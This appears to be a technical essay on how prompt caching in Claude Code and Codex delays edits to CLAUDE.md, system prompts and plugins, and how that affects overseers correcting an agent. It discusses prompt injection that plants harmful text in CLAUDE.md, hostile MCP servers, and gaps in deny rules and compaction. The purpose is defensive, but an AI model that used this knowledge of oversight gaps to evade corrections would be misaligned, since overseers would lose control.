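Claude Code reads the main CLAUDE.md files when a session starts and keeps them in memory. Editing one mid-session leaves the cache intact, but Anthropic writes that "the edit also doesn't apply." The agent keeps following the old version until the user restarts the program, clears the conversation or compacts it. CLAUDE.md files in subfolders load only when the agent first needs them, so an edit made before then does take effect.

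Someone who edits CLAUDE.md to correct a dangerous instruction could easily miss that the running session still uses the old version. Suppose the file tells the agent to run `make release` when the tests pass, and a developer discovers that the command now publishes straight to customers. The developer changes the line to `make staging`, saves the file and assumes the problem is solved. When the tests pass twenty minutes later, the agent still runs `make release`.

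Only about one in ten TraceLab sessions went through a compaction, so in most sessions the new line would never reach the agent unless someone took a further step.

The developer can fix this without a full re-read. A deny rule for `Bash(make release *)` blocks the command from the next tool call onward, though not a variant such as `make -C . release`. A message can tell the agent that its copy of CLAUDE.md is out of date and that it should use `make staging`. The edited file will apply to future sessions, and a compaction at the next convenient break will replace the old line in this one. Until then, the agent's context contains both the old instruction and the message contradicting it. The experiments described earlier suggest that the message will usually work if it gives the right command.

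The delay can also protect a session. If an injected instruction leads the agent to add something harmful to CLAUDE.md, the text doesn't immediately become a standing instruction. But compaction, which can start automatically, reloads the file from disk, so an overseer who suspects an injection should check CLAUDE.md before the next compaction as well as at the end of the session.

Resuming a session can cause a similar problem. A team might stop an agent, write a new rule against touching the billing database, and pass it to Claude Code with `--append-system-prompt` when resuming the conversation. By default, the conversation keeps the system prompt it started with, and the new rule applies only after a compaction. The option `--system-prompt-snapshot off` turns this behavior off, but a team that doesn't know about it could wrongly believe that the agent has received the rule.

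Plugins are the clearest example of cost delaying a change. A plugin can include an MCP server, an outside program that supplies the agent with tools. If applying a plugin change would force a full re-read of the context, Claude Code shows a warning and doesn't apply the change until the user runs `/reload-plugins --force`. If a user disables a plugin because its server is hostile, and the server's tools loaded upfront, the agent could keep those tools until the user notices the warning and forces the reload. In sessions without an interactive terminal, changes to a plugin's MCP servers wait for the next session. A deny rule covering the server's tools is faster in both situations.

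Anthropic's guide presents both the delay in applying CLAUDE.md edits and the intact cache as results of Claude Code reading the file once. Anthropic doesn't say that it delays the edits to save money. Applying an edit in place would mean reprocessing the whole conversation, but Claude Code could instead add the new version at the end, as it already does with notices about changed source files.

### Cheaper ways to change course

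Several product changes in 2026 replace an edit to earlier text with a message describing the change. The table combines Claude Code's version history with dates from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

| Change | Before | Now | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output style (how the agent writes) | Waited for `/clear` or a new session | Arrives as a message and applies at once | Claude Code 2.1.251 |
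| Effort level on Fable 5.1 | Broke the cache | Keeps the cache with an API key or a subscription | Claude Code 2.1.260 |
| Withdrawing a tool through the API | Required an edit to the tool list at the start | A message withdraws the tool | July 24, 2026 |
| Reminder for a single turn | Deleting it broke the cache | The reminder expires in place | September 1, 2026 |
| Adding a tool nobody had planned for | Required an edit to the tool list | A message carries the definition | September 22, 2026 |

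The last three are beta features for developers who build their own harnesses. They depend on mid-conversation system messages, which carry the developer's authority rather than the end user's. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* says that later system messages take precedence over earlier ones and the original system prompt. An overseer's program can therefore override a bad standing instruction by adding a system message, at almost no cost.

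The message has to follow a user turn or a tool result, so it can't reach the model while a tool is still running. Anthropic also advises stating what has changed instead of telling Claude to ignore the user, because Claude resists instructions that seem to work against the user.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message placed right after a tool result. Anthropic has trained these models to resist instructions hidden in tool results, and they may mistake the message for one. For these two models, Anthropic recommends that a harness put anything the user types mid-task in the user's turn. An overseer's correction could fail for the same reason, so a team should test its corrections on the model it uses.

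Quoting the attacker's text in the warning would be a mistake. Anthropic tells developers not to put web content or tool output in a system message, because that gives the text the developer's authority. Identifying the hostile page by its address or its position in the history is safer.

A message set to expire disappears from the model's view after the next user message, and a tool result counts as a user message. In a working agent, a temporary restriction sent this way, such as a ban on sending email while someone investigates, would last for only one step unless the harness repeated it. A restriction that has to last longer should go in an ordinary message and a deny rule.

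These changes make it much cheaper to redirect an agent or limit what it can do, but they don't make it cheaper to remove an injected instruction from the middle of its history.

### How Codex handles the same changes

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, follows similar rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists changes that can cause a cache miss, including a different model, a different set of tools, and new settings for the sandbox, approvals or working directory. Bolin, an OpenAI engineer, says the team handles changes to settings by adding a new message where possible.

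In Codex, the opening text tells the model which folders it may write to and when to ask for approval. If the user tightens those permissions, Codex adds a second set of instructions in the same format and leaves the first in place, so the model has two contradictory descriptions of what it may do. In Claude Code, changing the permission mode doesn't alter the system prompt, so this contradiction doesn't arise. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

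MCP servers can send a notice mid-session that their tools have changed. Bolin warns that acting on this notice during a long conversation can cause an expensive cache miss. With tool search on, Claude Code avoids this by using the first request's tool list for the whole conversation. In either agent, an overseer who withdraws a dangerous tool should make the server reject calls to it rather than rely on the model's tool list being current.

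Compaction in Codex is harder to inspect. As of January 2026, OpenAI's server returned a shortened history containing an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation. If the agent read an injected instruction before the compaction, an investigator can't read that item to check whether the instruction is still there. Rewinding to before the injection, or starting a new session, avoids this uncertainty.

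### Whether caching weakens oversight

The most urgent interventions don't depend on the context. A person can interrupt the agent, and a deny rule or a sandbox can block an action whatever the context contains. Enterprise customers can also use inference hooks, which hold each prompt they cover until the organization's security server allows or denies it. Caching doesn't make any of these slower or more expensive.

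An intact history also helps anyone who investigates an incident. If a harness only adds text, the transcript up to a given step shows what was in the model's context at that step, apart from encrypted reasoning and expired messages. Once a harness deletes text, the investigator needs a record of every edit to reconstruct that context.

But that is an argument for keeping a good log, which doesn't have to be the text the model reads. Claude Code already keeps the original messages in its transcript after it summarizes them. Since August 2026, enterprise customers have also been able to retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions from users' computers through Anthropic's Compliance API. An organization can therefore delete a hostile instruction from the agent's context and still preserve it as evidence. An append-only context doesn't guarantee a lasting record either, since Anthropic says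 Claude Code deletes local session files after 30 days by default.

Caching could still weaken oversight by discouraging people from intervening. Anthropic advises users to choose their model and effort level at the start, and adds, "The fewer changes you make mid-task, the higher your cache hit rate." This is sound advice for saving money, but someone who has followed it for months may hesitate to step in when an agent starts to go wrong.

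The warnings could reinforce that habit. Claude Code asks for confirmation of a model switch only while the cache is warm, which is when the agent is working or has just stopped, and when an overseer is most likely to need the change. Its usage report can show the likely cause of the latest cache miss, such as a change in tool definitions, so a deliberate safety measure can look the same as a configuration mistake.

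Anthropic gives no figures on how often people cancel a change after seeing one of these warnings, so the effect may be small. Confirming a model switch takes a moment, and an organization can skip the question with a hook. The held plugin reload is more worrying because nothing changes by default, and the same warning appears whether the plugin is unwanted or hostile. Claude Code could reduce that risk by blocking a disabled plugin's tools immediately and leaving only their definitions in place until the user agrees to the re-read.
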